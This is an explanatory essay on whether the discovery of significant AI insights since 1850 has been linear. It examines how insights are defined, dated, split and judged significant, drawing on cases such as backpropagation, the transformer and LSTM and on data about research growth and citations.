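# Counting significant AI insights since 1850: has progress been linear?

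## Counting ideas over time

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on faster computers and more data, and partly on ideas that let machines do new things, such as a new way to represent a problem or train a program. Several people have tried to count these ideas. They list and date the main ones since about 1850, then look at whether the rate of new ideas has stayed constant, risen or fallen.

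The unit of counting is usually called an *insight*, a new idea that lets a machine do more without using more resources. This definition follows the Median Group, a research group that drew up the best-known list of insights and used it to forecast general AI (a system able to do most of the mental work that people do). The forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* reproduces the group's wording. A bigger computer or budget can also make a machine more capable, but neither counts as an insight.

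### A short chronology

George Boole's *The Laws of Thought* (1854) expressed logical reasoning as algebra. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that can be written as instructions. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a simplified mathematical model of the neuron in 1943, and in 1950 Turing proposed judging machine intelligence by conversation. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron (1957) was a simple network of artificial neurons that learned from examples. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, trains networks with several layers by working backward from the error at the output to calculate how much to adjust each connection. Long short-term memory, or LSTM (1997), is a network for sequences such as speech, with a protected memory that carries information across many steps.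 The transformer (2017) is a network that uses an operation called attention to compare each word in a passage directly with the others, and it can process a whole passage at once during training. Reasoning models, which OpenAI brought to the public in 2024 with o1, are language models that learn to write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

A chronology needs sorting before anyone can count the insights in it. The Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* lists McCulloch and Pitts's paper, but also C-3PO from *Star Wars* (1977) and the Furby toy (1998).

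### The cumulative count

Eight of the items above can serve as a complete list: Boole's logic, Turing's universal machine, the artificial neuron, the perceptron, backpropagation, LSTM, the transformer and reasoning models. (The list omits Turing's conversation test because it is a way to judge machines rather than build them.) The *cumulative count*, N(t), is the number of listed insights dated up to year t. Here N(1900) = 1, N(1950) = 3, N(2000) = 6 and N(2024) = 8. The *rate of discovery* is the number of new insights per year, which is the slope of the cumulative count. The rate was 0.06 a year between 1950 and 2000 (3 in 50 years) and about 0.08 a year between 2000 and 2024 (2 in 24 years). Removing either of the last two items would turn this apparent rise into a fall, so eight items are far too few to establish a trend.

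With a longer list, N(t) can take three basic shapes. The numbers below are invented.

| Year | Straight line | Upward curve | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 36 |
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 64 |
| 60 | 60 | 26 | 82 |
| 80 | 80 | 52 | 94 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The straight line gains 20 insights in every 20-year period, which is *linear accumulation*. The upward curve gains 4 in the first period and 48 in the last, so the rate of discovery is rising. The flattening curve gains 36 in the first and only 6 in the last. All three reach 100, so you can't tell from the total alone how the rate changed. Because N(t) never goes down, a slowdown in discovery only makes the curve rise less steeply, which is easy to misread as healthy growth.

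"Constant rate" can also mean constant *percentage* growth, which is exponential, and economists usually use it this way. On the straight line above, the stock of insights doubles between years 20 and 40 but grows by only a quarter between years 80 and 100. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model growth in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance. They count anything slower than exponential growth as "fizzling out", which would include a straight line in efficiency. Whether a straight line in insights means the same thing depends on how much each insight adds, which a count doesn't measure.

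Real discovery may fit none of the three shapes and instead come in bursts. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, and counted a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running. The yearly share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of neural networks, and again after the transformer, and it decayed after each jump. This is a very low bar for an idea, though, because a newly fashionable word counts for as much as backpropagation.

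### Per year, per researcher, and capability

People who discuss the pace of AI often confuse three quantities. Insights per year is the slope of N(t). Insights per researcher is that slope divided by the number of researchers. Capability is what the machines can do.

The number of insights per year can hold steady while the number per researcher falls. Suppose a field finds two insights every year, and its workforce starts at 1,000 and doubles every 14 years. The annual yield per 1,000 researchers is 2 insights in year 0, 1 in year 14, 0.5 in year 28 and 0.25 in year 42. The cumulative count N(t) still rises in a straight line, so a chart of N(t) would not show that each insight takes eight times as many researchers in year 42 as it did at the start.

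The 14-year doubling time has some evidence behind it. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) cites an estimate that scientific publications of all kinds have doubled every 14 years since 1952, and suggests that computer science publications doubled about every 12 years between 2007 and 2019.

The rate per researcher and the rate for the whole field can move in opposite directions. If the number of researchers doubles and each finds 30 percent less per year, the field finds 40 percent more. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that each improvement to AI systems may take more work even as improvements come faster, because more contributors work in parallel and shared methods keep them from repeating one another's steps. Output per researcher is one measure of *research productivity*, which is research output divided by research effort. Effort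 can include money and computation as well as people.

Capability is further removed from the count. In Cunningham and colleagues' baseline model, it depends on algorithmic efficiency, which new ideas improve, and on the amount of computation used in training. So capability can rise in a year with no insights. For example, IBM's *The history of AI* calls GPT-3, the language model OpenAI launched in 2020, a landmark because of its unprecedented size, which is not in itself an insight. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

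An insight can also take decades to raise capability much. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes neural network research as stagnant for nearly 60 years after the perceptron. That is too strong, since backpropagation and LSTM both date from that period, but the large practical benefits did come late.

### How fast research effort has grown

Most of the data on AI research effort concern papers and the people who write them, and so measure effort rather than ideas. Tang and colleagues treated every new AI preprint (a paper posted online, often before peer review) as an innovation, and concluded that innovation in 2019 was more than 148 times as fast as in 1994. If every paper were an insight, N(t) would clearly curve upward.

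The newest broad figures are Stanford HAI's, which come from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five leading AI conferences. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts authors as well as papers, using the preprint server arXiv, the computer science bibliography DBLP (which indexes formal publications) and submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers a longer period, with about 603,000 papers from AI journals and conferences going back to 1990. The doubling times in the table below are calculated from the published figures.

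| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in computer science | 2013–2024 | 102,000 to 258,000 | 8 years | Stanford HAI |
| Papers at five AI conferences | 2014–2024 | 1,206 to 12,026 | 3 years | *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* |
| Authors submitting to ICLR | 2017–2025 | 25-fold | under 2 years | Li and colleagues |
| Computer science authors on arXiv | 2021–2025 | 156,000 to 309,000 | 4 years | Li and colleagues |
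| Authors of formal computer science publications | 2010–12 to 2021–23 | about 2.1-fold | 10 years | Li and colleagues |
| AI journal papers | three decades from 1990 | 18-fold | 7 years | *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* |
| AI conference papers | three decades from 1990 | 8-fold | 10 years | *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* |

The shortest doubling times probably overstate the growth in effort. Researchers who would have published anyway began posting preprints. Li and colleagues found that the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while formal publications only doubled. The 2014 conference total is low because one of the five conferences, IJCAI, did not meet that year. Many newcomers to AI also came from neighbouring fields. Lu and colleagues tracked about 919,000 switches between subfields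 of computer science and found that 54 percent ended in AI.

Stanford HAI's doubling time of eight years seems the most reasonable single figure for AI papers, although definitions of an AI paper vary. Stanford HAI classified 40.9 percent of computer science publications as AI in 2024. Lu and colleagues, who sorted papers from the same database by different rules, put the share at over 55 percent in 2025. If the number of insights per year had stayed flat from 2013 to 2024, the field would have published about two and a half times as many papers per insight in 2024 as in 2013.

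The number of papers is a decent stand-in for the number of researchers. Li and colleagues tested this with an identity. When authors share credit for a paper equally, the number of papers equals the number of authors times the average output per author, so growth in papers splits exactly into those two parts. For the AI categories on arXiv, growth in authors accounts for 102.7 percent of the growth in papers, and average output fell slightly. However, the number of authors overstates effort, because many new authors contribute little. Authors who first appeared on arXiv in computer science after 2021 averaged a third of a paper each in 2025, compared with nearly one paper for those who published there in both 2021 and 2025.

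Growth may have slowed recently. Stanford HAI reports that AI publications rose 6.3 percent in 2024, a pace that would double the total in about 11 years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the number of authors in five AI subfields peaked in 2023. Some of this apparent slowdown could be due to databases taking years to index recent work. Publication counts also exclude much of the work done inside companies. By Stanford HAI's figures, industry produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025 but only 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024.

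### Why forecasters care

Suppose general AI needs 20 more insights. On the straight line in the invented table, they take 20 years. On the upward curve, they take about 8 years at the last period's pace, and fewer if the curve keeps steepening. On the flattening curve, they take 67 years at the last period's pace, and may never all arrive if the rate keeps falling. The Median Group's forecast assumed the straight line.

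The number of insights per researcher matters as soon as the workforce stops growing at its old pace. In the earlier example, the field finds two insights a year. If its workforce stops growing in year 28 while the yield per researcher keeps halving every 14 years, the field finds one insight a year by year 42, and its cumulative total no longer rises in a straight line.

A much larger change in the other direction now looks possible, because AI systems have begun to do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Whether progress would then accelerate, hold steady or fade depends on diminishing returns, meaning how much more effort each further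 advance takes. They think the evidence leans toward acceleration but stress that it is thin.

Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point actually raises it by 9 percent, though they think this figure has been increasing.

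Both forecasts depend on how much discovery a given amount of effort has produced in the past. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple measure of algorithmic efficiency that covers only 2019 to 2026. A dated list of insights is much cruder but can start in 1850.

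## What counts as one insight

Dating an insight requires first deciding what it includes. Attention and the transformer, for example, could count as one insight or two. The Median Group's definition separates new ideas from bigger budgets but gives no way to separate one new idea from the next.

### Five possible units

A list can count at least five kinds of thing.

| Unit | Includes | Leaves out |
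|---|---|---|
| Idea | A principle that others can act on, such as Turing's universal machine | The later work that makes it practical |
| Theorem | A proved result, such as Rosenblatt's proof that a perceptron can learn to separate any two groups that a flat boundary divides | Methods that work without a proof, including much of modern AI |
| Algorithm | A procedure exact enough to program, such as backpropagation | The broader principles behind the procedure |
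| Working system | A machine or program that does the job, such as Rosenblatt's room-sized Mark I Perceptron | Ideas that nobody has built yet |
| Demonstration at scale | Evidence that a known method succeeds on a hard problem, such as AlexNet | Most first inventions, which start small |

The eight-item list above mixes these units. The universal machine is an idea, backpropagation is an algorithm, and the perceptron was a working system. Demonstrations at scale fit the Median Group's definition worst, because the extra capability may come from more computation. But they are hard to leave out, since they often persuade a field that an idea works.

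### Backpropagation as one entry or six

Backpropagation makes a single backward sweep to find how each of a network's weights (the adjustable strengths of its connections) affects the error. The table lists six steps towards it. Most of the dates come from *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented LSTM. The date for Bryson comes from Schmidhuber's earlier post, *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014).

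| Year | Who | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| 1676 | Gottfried Leibniz | The chain rule, for working out how a change passes through a series of functions |
| 1847 | Augustin-Louis Cauchy | Gradient descent, which reduces an error by repeated steps in the steepest downward direction |
| 1960–61 | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson | Passing the effects of changes backward through the stages of a controlled process |
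| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | An efficient backward method for any network of smooth calculations |
| 1974, 1982 | Paul Werbos | A working program, then a proposal to train neural networks this way |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Experiments in which a network's inner layers learned useful features |

Cauchy was trying to compute the orbits of heavenly bodies, which meant solving equations with six unknowns. As Lemaréchal explains in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method* (2012), Cauchy combined the equations into a single quantity that is zero at the solution, then reduced it step by step. He promised a fuller paper on the method but seems never to have written it.

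Backpropagation applies the chain rule in a way that avoids repeated calculation. Some people argue that it is just the chain rule, because the chain rule and gradient descent are enough in principle to train a network. But using the chain rule directly can be far too slow to be practical. Take a network with ten inputs, ten inner layers of ten units each, and one output. Ten billion separate paths lead from any one input to the output, and the direct method adds up the effect along every path. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) sets out the backward method, which starts at the output. It stores how much each unit affects the final result, then reuses that figure for all the units that feed into it, so it uses each of the network's roughly 1,000 connections once.

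NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to read English aloud, had 18,629 weights. Nudging each weight in turn to see its effect would have taken 18,630 runs of the network. Griewank quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who said that computing a function together with all these effects usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. The backward sweep therefore counts as an insight under the Median Group's definition, because it lets the same computer do far more.

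It is harder to say who found it. Schmidhuber argues that Kelley and Bryson's systems passed information back only from each stage to the one before it, and did not take advantage of missing connections. Linnainmaa's method was general, but he wanted it to estimate rounding errors. According to Griewank, Gerardi Ostrowski had used the same method on models of chemical processes about five years earlier, and others reached it through circuit design and software compilers. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) treats backpropagation as essentially equivalent to this general method.

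Werbos had the algorithm by about 1971, as Liu recounts in *backstory of backpropagation*, but his Harvard committee first doubted it and then judged it too trivial for a doctorate. He used it in his 1974 thesis to fit a model of nationalism. Rumelhart reinvented it in 1982 without knowing of Werbos. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described "a new learning procedure" and cited four works, none of them by Kelley, Linnainmaa or Werbos. Schmidhuber calls the paper an experimental analysis of a known method, made possible by computation about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970. Both descriptions are partly right, because the algorithm was old but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that it could make a network's inner layers learn useful features.

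The date of backpropagation depends on what counts as the insight. The idea goes back at least to 1962, when Rosenblatt tried to send error signals back through a perceptron's layers using rules of thumb. The algorithm dates from 1970 or a little earlier, and a working system from 1974. The demonstration at scale could be as late as 2010, when Schmidhuber's team used plain backpropagation on graphics chips to set a record on a standard image-recognition test. Dating the insight by its oldest essential ingredient would give 1676. If backpropagation gets only one entry, the best candidate is the efficient backward sweep, because that step reduced the computation needed.

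The choice of what counts as one insight can reverse a trend. The eight-item list has one entry for backpropagation, dated 1986, and its rate rises slightly, from 0.06 insights a year for 1950 to 2000 to about 0.08 a year later. Replacing that entry with backpropagation's four steps since 1850 doubles the earlier rate to 0.12 and leaves the later rate unchanged, so the rise becomes a fall.

### The transformer and its parts

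Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer in 2017 largely from parts that other researchers already used. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention to machine translation in 2014, so that a network could draw on different words of the original sentence as it produced each word of the translation. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output to help signals pass through many layers, became popular with ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition network. Layer normalisation (2016) rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep training stable.

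These parts have forerunners too. Schmidhuber describes ResNet as a version of his own team's Highway Net, published seven months earlier, and Liu finds residual connections in a figure in Rosenblatt's 1962 book. Schmidhuber also claims that he published a kind of transformer in March 1991, in which a network learned to keep rewriting the connections that turn inputs into outputs. He says this amounts to a transformer with "linearized" attention, apart from normalisation. A standard transformer adds further operations, including the softmax, which turns raw scores into proportions that add up to one. The two systems are mathematically similar, but someone who had read only the 1991 paper would still have had much to work out before they could build the 2017 one.

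Vaswani and colleagues' main new step was to remove the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. Earlier translation systems had added attention to such a network. Removing it lets the transformer process a whole training passage at once. None of the three older parts had made that possible in its earlier setting, which is a good reason to count the combination as a further insight. One objection is that the gain depends partly on graphics chips, which are good at doing many calculations at once. Another is that combinations multiply quickly, since ten known parts can combine in 1,013 ways. A workable rule would count a combination only when it does something its parts could not do in their earlier systems.

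Under that rule, the transformer becomes four entries: attention, residual connections, layer normalisation and the combination of the three. The eight-item list then has five insights after 2000 instead of two, which raises the rate for that period from about 0.08 a year to 0.21. If the transformer instead stays a single entry but moves to 1991, as Schmidhuber's claim would suggest, only one insight remains after 2000 and the rate drops to 0.04.

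### Multiple discovery and disputes over credit

People often invent the same thing independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) drew on a list of 148 inventions that more than one person had made at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, in which at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought electric railways were bound to happen once railways and electric motors existed.

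Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He hypothesized that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once need special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). This is hard to refute, because anyone can claim that somebody else would have made a lone discovery later. The idea is itself something of a multiple because, as Merton (1963) pointed out, scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and many others had been noticing multiples for a century and a half.

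Treating a multiple as one insight avoids counting the same discovery six times. But even a list of multiples depends on how broadly each invention is defined. Ogburn and Thomas listed five claimants to the steamboat. If each man's design counts as a separate invention, there are five inventions and no multiple.

Multiples are also hard to date when the discoveries are far apart. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents almost simultaneously, as Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?*, so choosing between them hardly changes the date. But the independent discoveries of backpropagation span about two decades. Liu distinguishes priority (being first) from paternity (being the source of later work). He credits Linnainmaa with priority but not paternity, because hardly anyone cited the Finnish thesis before the 2010s, and Rumelhart with paternity but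 not priority. He credits Werbos with both, although Linnainmaa's thesis is a year older than Werbos's algorithm. Priority is the right test for a history of who thought of what, but paternity is better for measuring the pace of AI, because an unread thesis can't speed up the field.

Inventors don't always claim priority. Synced (2020) reported on a public dispute in which Hinton wrote that press accounts naming him as the inventor of backpropagation were "completely wrong". Oriol Vinyals, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wished that credit would go to ideas instead of people. Counting insights requires this, but the evidence about ideas often comes from people with a stake in the credit.

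In his history of AI, Schmidhuber holds that researchers had derived virtually all the field's fundamental modern concepts before 2000, so his section titles stop there. A count of those titles would stop rising after 2000 whatever had happened since. His references to original papers are valuable, but he acknowledges that his prominent mentions of his own team may look like a conflict of interest. Priority claims also tend to move insights to earlier dates. Historians have had 40 years to look for forerunners of the 1986 backpropagation paper and only nine to look for forerunners of the transformer, so more of the recent dates may still move.

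### What a start date of 1850 does

Starting the count in 1850 is also a choice. The forum post *More Insight Timelines* notes that the Median Group's own timeline goes back to Han-dynasty China. A start in 1850 leaves out Bayes's rule (1763), which gives the right way to update a probability on new evidence. It also leaves out least squares, a method for fitting a formula to scattered data that Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805. Schmidhuber points out that least squares is mathematically identical to a simple neural network with one layer of weights. Carl Friedrich Gauss said he had found the method first. According to Lemaréchal, Gauss thought the idea so simple that he was surprised nobody had thought of it a century earlier.

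In 1906 Andrei Markov introduced Markov chains, which are sequences in which the probability of each item depends on the one before. He used them in 1913 to analyse the letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Boole meets the 1850 cutoff through *The Laws of Thought* (1854), but Schmidhuber dates Boolean algebra to 1847, the same year as Cauchy's gradient descent. Dating insights strictly by first publication would exclude both.

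Starting the count in 1850 excludes the chain rule, Bayes's rule, least squares and gradient descent. This lowers N(t) by four in every later year but doesn't change the slope after 1850. Adding these four to the eight-item list makes the curve bend upward over the longer period, because four insights fall in the roughly 175 years before 1850 and eight in a similar span afterwards.

Many early entries had nothing to do with AI when they were written. Cauchy was computing orbits, Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in mathematical logic, and McCulloch and Pitts were modelling the brain. Counting only ideas meant for intelligent machines could remove everything before the perceptron from the eight-item list, and discovery would seem to begin in 1957.

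The opposite rule is to count any idea that AI later used, so the total for an earlier period rises whenever AI researchers borrow old mathematics or physics. Recent image generators, for example, build on twentieth-century physics.

A reasonable compromise is to date an idea by its first use in a learning machine. The date for gradient descent then moves from 1847 to about 1960, when Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used it to train a single artificial neuron. This rule reflects when the field acquired an idea, but it gives no obvious date for pure theory such as the universal machine.

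### When a consistent rule is enough

The best defence of counting is that the trend can be meaningful even if the total is arbitrary. Suppose one person lists each insight once and another splits every insight into three parts with similar dates. The second list is three times as long and grows three times as fast, but if the first grows linearly, so does the second. Splitting also leaves a forecast unchanged, provided the forecaster counts the missing insights in the same unit. Twenty missing insights at one a year take 20 years, and so do 60 at three a year.

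The eight-item list roughly follows this pattern. If only backpropagation is split, the rate of insights falls after 2000 instead of rising. Splitting the transformer as well gives 0.12 insights a year before 2000 and 0.21 afterwards, a steeper rise than on the original list.

The defence fails when a list splits insights more finely in some periods than in others. The listed rate is the underlying rate, measured in some fixed unit, multiplied by the average number of entries per insight. Suppose a field finds one insight every two years throughout, and the list has one entry for each insight before 1950 but two for each one after. The listed rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 a year, although discovery has not sped up. If the underlying rate instead halves in 1950, the listed rate stays at 0.5, and the chart shows a straight line even though discovery has slowed.

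Splitting probably gets finer towards the present, because people know recent work in more detail. Boole's system of logic is a single entry on the eight-item list, while each part of the transformer has its own paper, name and date. Authors may also split the work they know best more finely. Schmidhuber's main chronology has 16 sections, starting with the chain rule in 1676, and six of them cover February 1990 to June 1991, mostly with work by his own team. Counting each section as one insight would place more than a third of all insights since 1676 in a period of less than 18 months.

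## How researchers decide which insights are significant

Thousands of AI papers a year contain a new idea, so anyone listing significant insights has to leave most of them out. The *significance threshold* is the minimum importance an insight needs to be listed. To apply one, researchers can rely on an expert's judgment, compare each candidate with a reference insight, measure the space it gets in reference works, or count citations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, combines several tests.

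### Expert judgment

The simplest method is to let one expert choose. An expert can judge things that no statistic captures, such as which of two similar papers contained the step that made a method work. The main weakness is that another expert might choose differently, and one person's list doesn't show how much experts would disagree.

An expert can make the judgment more concrete by picking one well-known insight as a reference and including only candidates that seem at least as important, as the Median Group did with LSTM. This keeps the threshold steady only if the expert's opinion of the reference insight doesn't change, and LSTM's reputation rose enormously in the two decades after 1997. Some comparisons are also very hard to make, such as Boole's logic with LSTM, because the two insights have almost nothing in common.

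The best evidence on how much AI experts agree comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and again in 2021, its organisers sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees and compared the decisions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examined the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the second.

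| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. The committees agreed less on which papers deserved special presentation. In 2021 one picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues caution that these choices also depend on a paper's appeal to a broad audience. They also surveyed authors, and found that co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time. Random rankings would disagree half the time, so even direct comparison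 by people who know the work well is quite unreliable.

After correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' separate ratings of potential impact correlated slightly more strongly with citations, at 0.16. The most cited of the rejected papers they traced had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

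These results apply only partly to historical significance. Reviewers judge papers before anyone has used them, and many of the split decisions concerned borderline work. Telling backpropagation from a minor paper is much easier after 40 years. Historians would probably agree with each other more than reviewers do, although some of that agreement would come from having read the same textbooks. The experiments are most relevant to insights close to the threshold and to those from the last few years, about which a historian knows little more than a reviewer does.

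Using more raters reduces random disagreement. In Cortes and Lawrence's simulation, adding reviewers made decisions more consistent, with diminishing returns. But they point out that two committees could also agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references.

### Space in reference works

In *Human Accomplishment* (2003), the American political scientist Charles Murray ranked about 4,000 people in the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950. To avoid relying on one person's opinion, he measured how much attention many experts gave each person. He assumed that experts give more space to more important people and achievements, according to a review by The Atlas Society. For each field he collected histories, biographical dictionaries and chronologies. For Western art he used 14 works and recorded details such as how many pages mentioned each artist, according to The American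 Conservative.

In *Human Accomplishment*, a person counts as significant if at least half of the qualifying sources for a field mention them. Murray conceded that this cutoff was arbitrary. He then scored each significant figure by their share of the attention, from 1 for the least-covered in the field to 100 for the most-covered. The scores can't be compared between fields, because each field has its own scale.

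The same method could rank insights. Suppose a set of AI histories devotes 30 pages to backpropagation, the most of any insight, 10 to LSTM and 5 to the least-covered insight. LSTM is a fifth of the way from the least coverage to the most, so its index on a scale of 1 to 100 is 1 + 99 × 5/25, or about 21. If the next editions add 55 pages on the transformer and change nothing else, LSTM's index falls to 1 + 99 × 5/50, or about 11. A threshold of 20 would then exclude LSTM, even though historians' opinion of it has not changed.

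The index's main weakness is that it repeats its sources' omissions and overemphasis. Reference works tend to give recent achievements too much space, and Murray ended his count at 1950 partly to limit this. Applying the same cutoff to AI would exclude almost all of its insights.

### Citation counts

Citation counts reflect the behaviour of thousands of researchers, and anyone can check them. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications*, Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez (2024) searched a large index of scientific journals for AI papers from 1991 to 2022. They found 3,044 with at least 100 citations but only 58 with at least 1,000, so raising the threshold tenfold would remove 98 percent of the list.

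Even finding the right papers is difficult. Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez searched for both "artificial intelligence" and "AI", and tried to discard papers where "AI" meant something else, such as artificial insemination. Yet 35 of the highly cited articles came from *Theriogenology*, a journal about animal reproduction, only four fewer than from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. A search can also miss papers that never use the phrase. The abstract of the 2017 transformer paper, for example, doesn't mention artificial intelligence.

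The main weakness of citation counts for measuring a trend is that citations become easier to collect as a field grows. More papers are available to cite earlier work, so lesser work passes a fixed threshold of 1,000 citations over time. The obvious corrections are worse because they determine the trend regardless of the data. If a compiler takes the most cited 1 percent of papers from each year, the number of "significant" papers rises exactly as fast as the total number of papers. Taking the top ten from each year always produces a straight line.

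Citations also measure use more than originality. According to Scientific American, eight of this century's ten most cited papers are about machine learning. The magazine quotes an information scientist who calls raw citation counts "crude metrics". Researchers also stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge, which is why few people who train a network by gradient descent cite Cauchy.

### Epoch AI's notability criteria

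Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the current documentation for its database, sets out six ways for a model to qualify as notable. One is enough.

| Ground | What the documentation requires |
|---|---|
| Performance | "state of the art performance", usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test) |
| Citations | "over 5000 citations" |
| Historical importance | "an equivalent level of historical significance" |
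| Use | "over one million monthly active users" |
| Training cost | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater |
| Staff discretion | "notability at least as great as the criteria above" |

Combining criteria helps to catch models that any single test would miss. For example, many early neural networks performed worse than rival methods but can qualify as historically important because they influenced later work. But the six criteria measure different things, and several of their thresholds change over time. An older version of the documentation, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, required only 1,000 citations, and Epoch AI's data page still gave that figure in July 2026.

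The larger difficulty for anyone counting insights is that Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) lists models rather than insights. Its purpose is to support research on trends in AI, such as how much computation people use to train models. To be included, a model must have a learning component and must have been trained. For example, Epoch AI includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, but excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of system, although it accepts that the work was historically significant.

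These rules would remove Boole's logic, Turing's universal machine and the artificial neuron from the eight-item list, and would count backpropagation only through a network trained with it. They can also count a single insight dozens of times, because every transformer that sets a record or costs enough to train can qualify separately. A model can be notable for its cost alone, which the Median Group's definition of an insight specifically excludes.

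Coverage also changes over time. In June 2026 the full database, including models that are not notable, had 215 entries from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. Epoch AI describes its coverage of the earlier period as "quite sparse", with entries that come mainly from textbooks and reviews instead of a systematic search. If each entry were counted as an insight, much of the sharp rise after 2010 would reflect bigger budgets, more thorough searching and repeated use of the same few ideas. The database is more useful as a source of candidates, from which a compiler could record only the models that introduced a new method.

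### Delayed recognition

The results of all these methods depend heavily on when someone applies them, as LSTM shows. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) reported that their network solved artificial tasks that no earlier recurrent network had solved. But LSTM only became widely used in the 2010s, and by 2016 Google was using it for speech recognition and translation.

Schmidhuber told Serious Science that by the end of the 2010s the LSTM paper was collecting more citations a year than any other computer science paper of the twentieth century. That is his claim about his own work, but Nature ranked the paper as the tenth most cited of 2023, 26 years after publication. An expert listing the main AI insights in 2005 could easily have left it out.

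Researchers who study citations call a paper with a long quiet period and a sudden rise a *sleeping beauty*. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the effect in 22 million papers. For each one, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. Their "beauty coefficient", B, adds up how far the paper fell below that line:

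B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

In this formula, cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. Suppose a paper receives 0, 1, 1, 2 and 20 citations in its first five years. The line runs through 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the yearly terms are 0, 4, 9, 6.5 and 0, and B is 19.5. A paper whose citations rose along the line to the same peak would have a B of zero.

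Ke and colleagues found that values of B form a continuous range, from slight delays to more than a century, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. One of the highest values belongs to a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few and is now a standard tool in machine learning. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. The lasso (1996), a statistical method that discards the less useful variables in a prediction, is closer to LSTM's age. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) classes it as a sleeping beauty.

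Some of these delays could be accidental. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists choose citations at random, and one simulated paper goes unnoticed for ten years before becoming widely cited. But chance probably can't explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, while keeping them in time order, the highest B was 30. With the actual citations, one paper had a B of 1,722.

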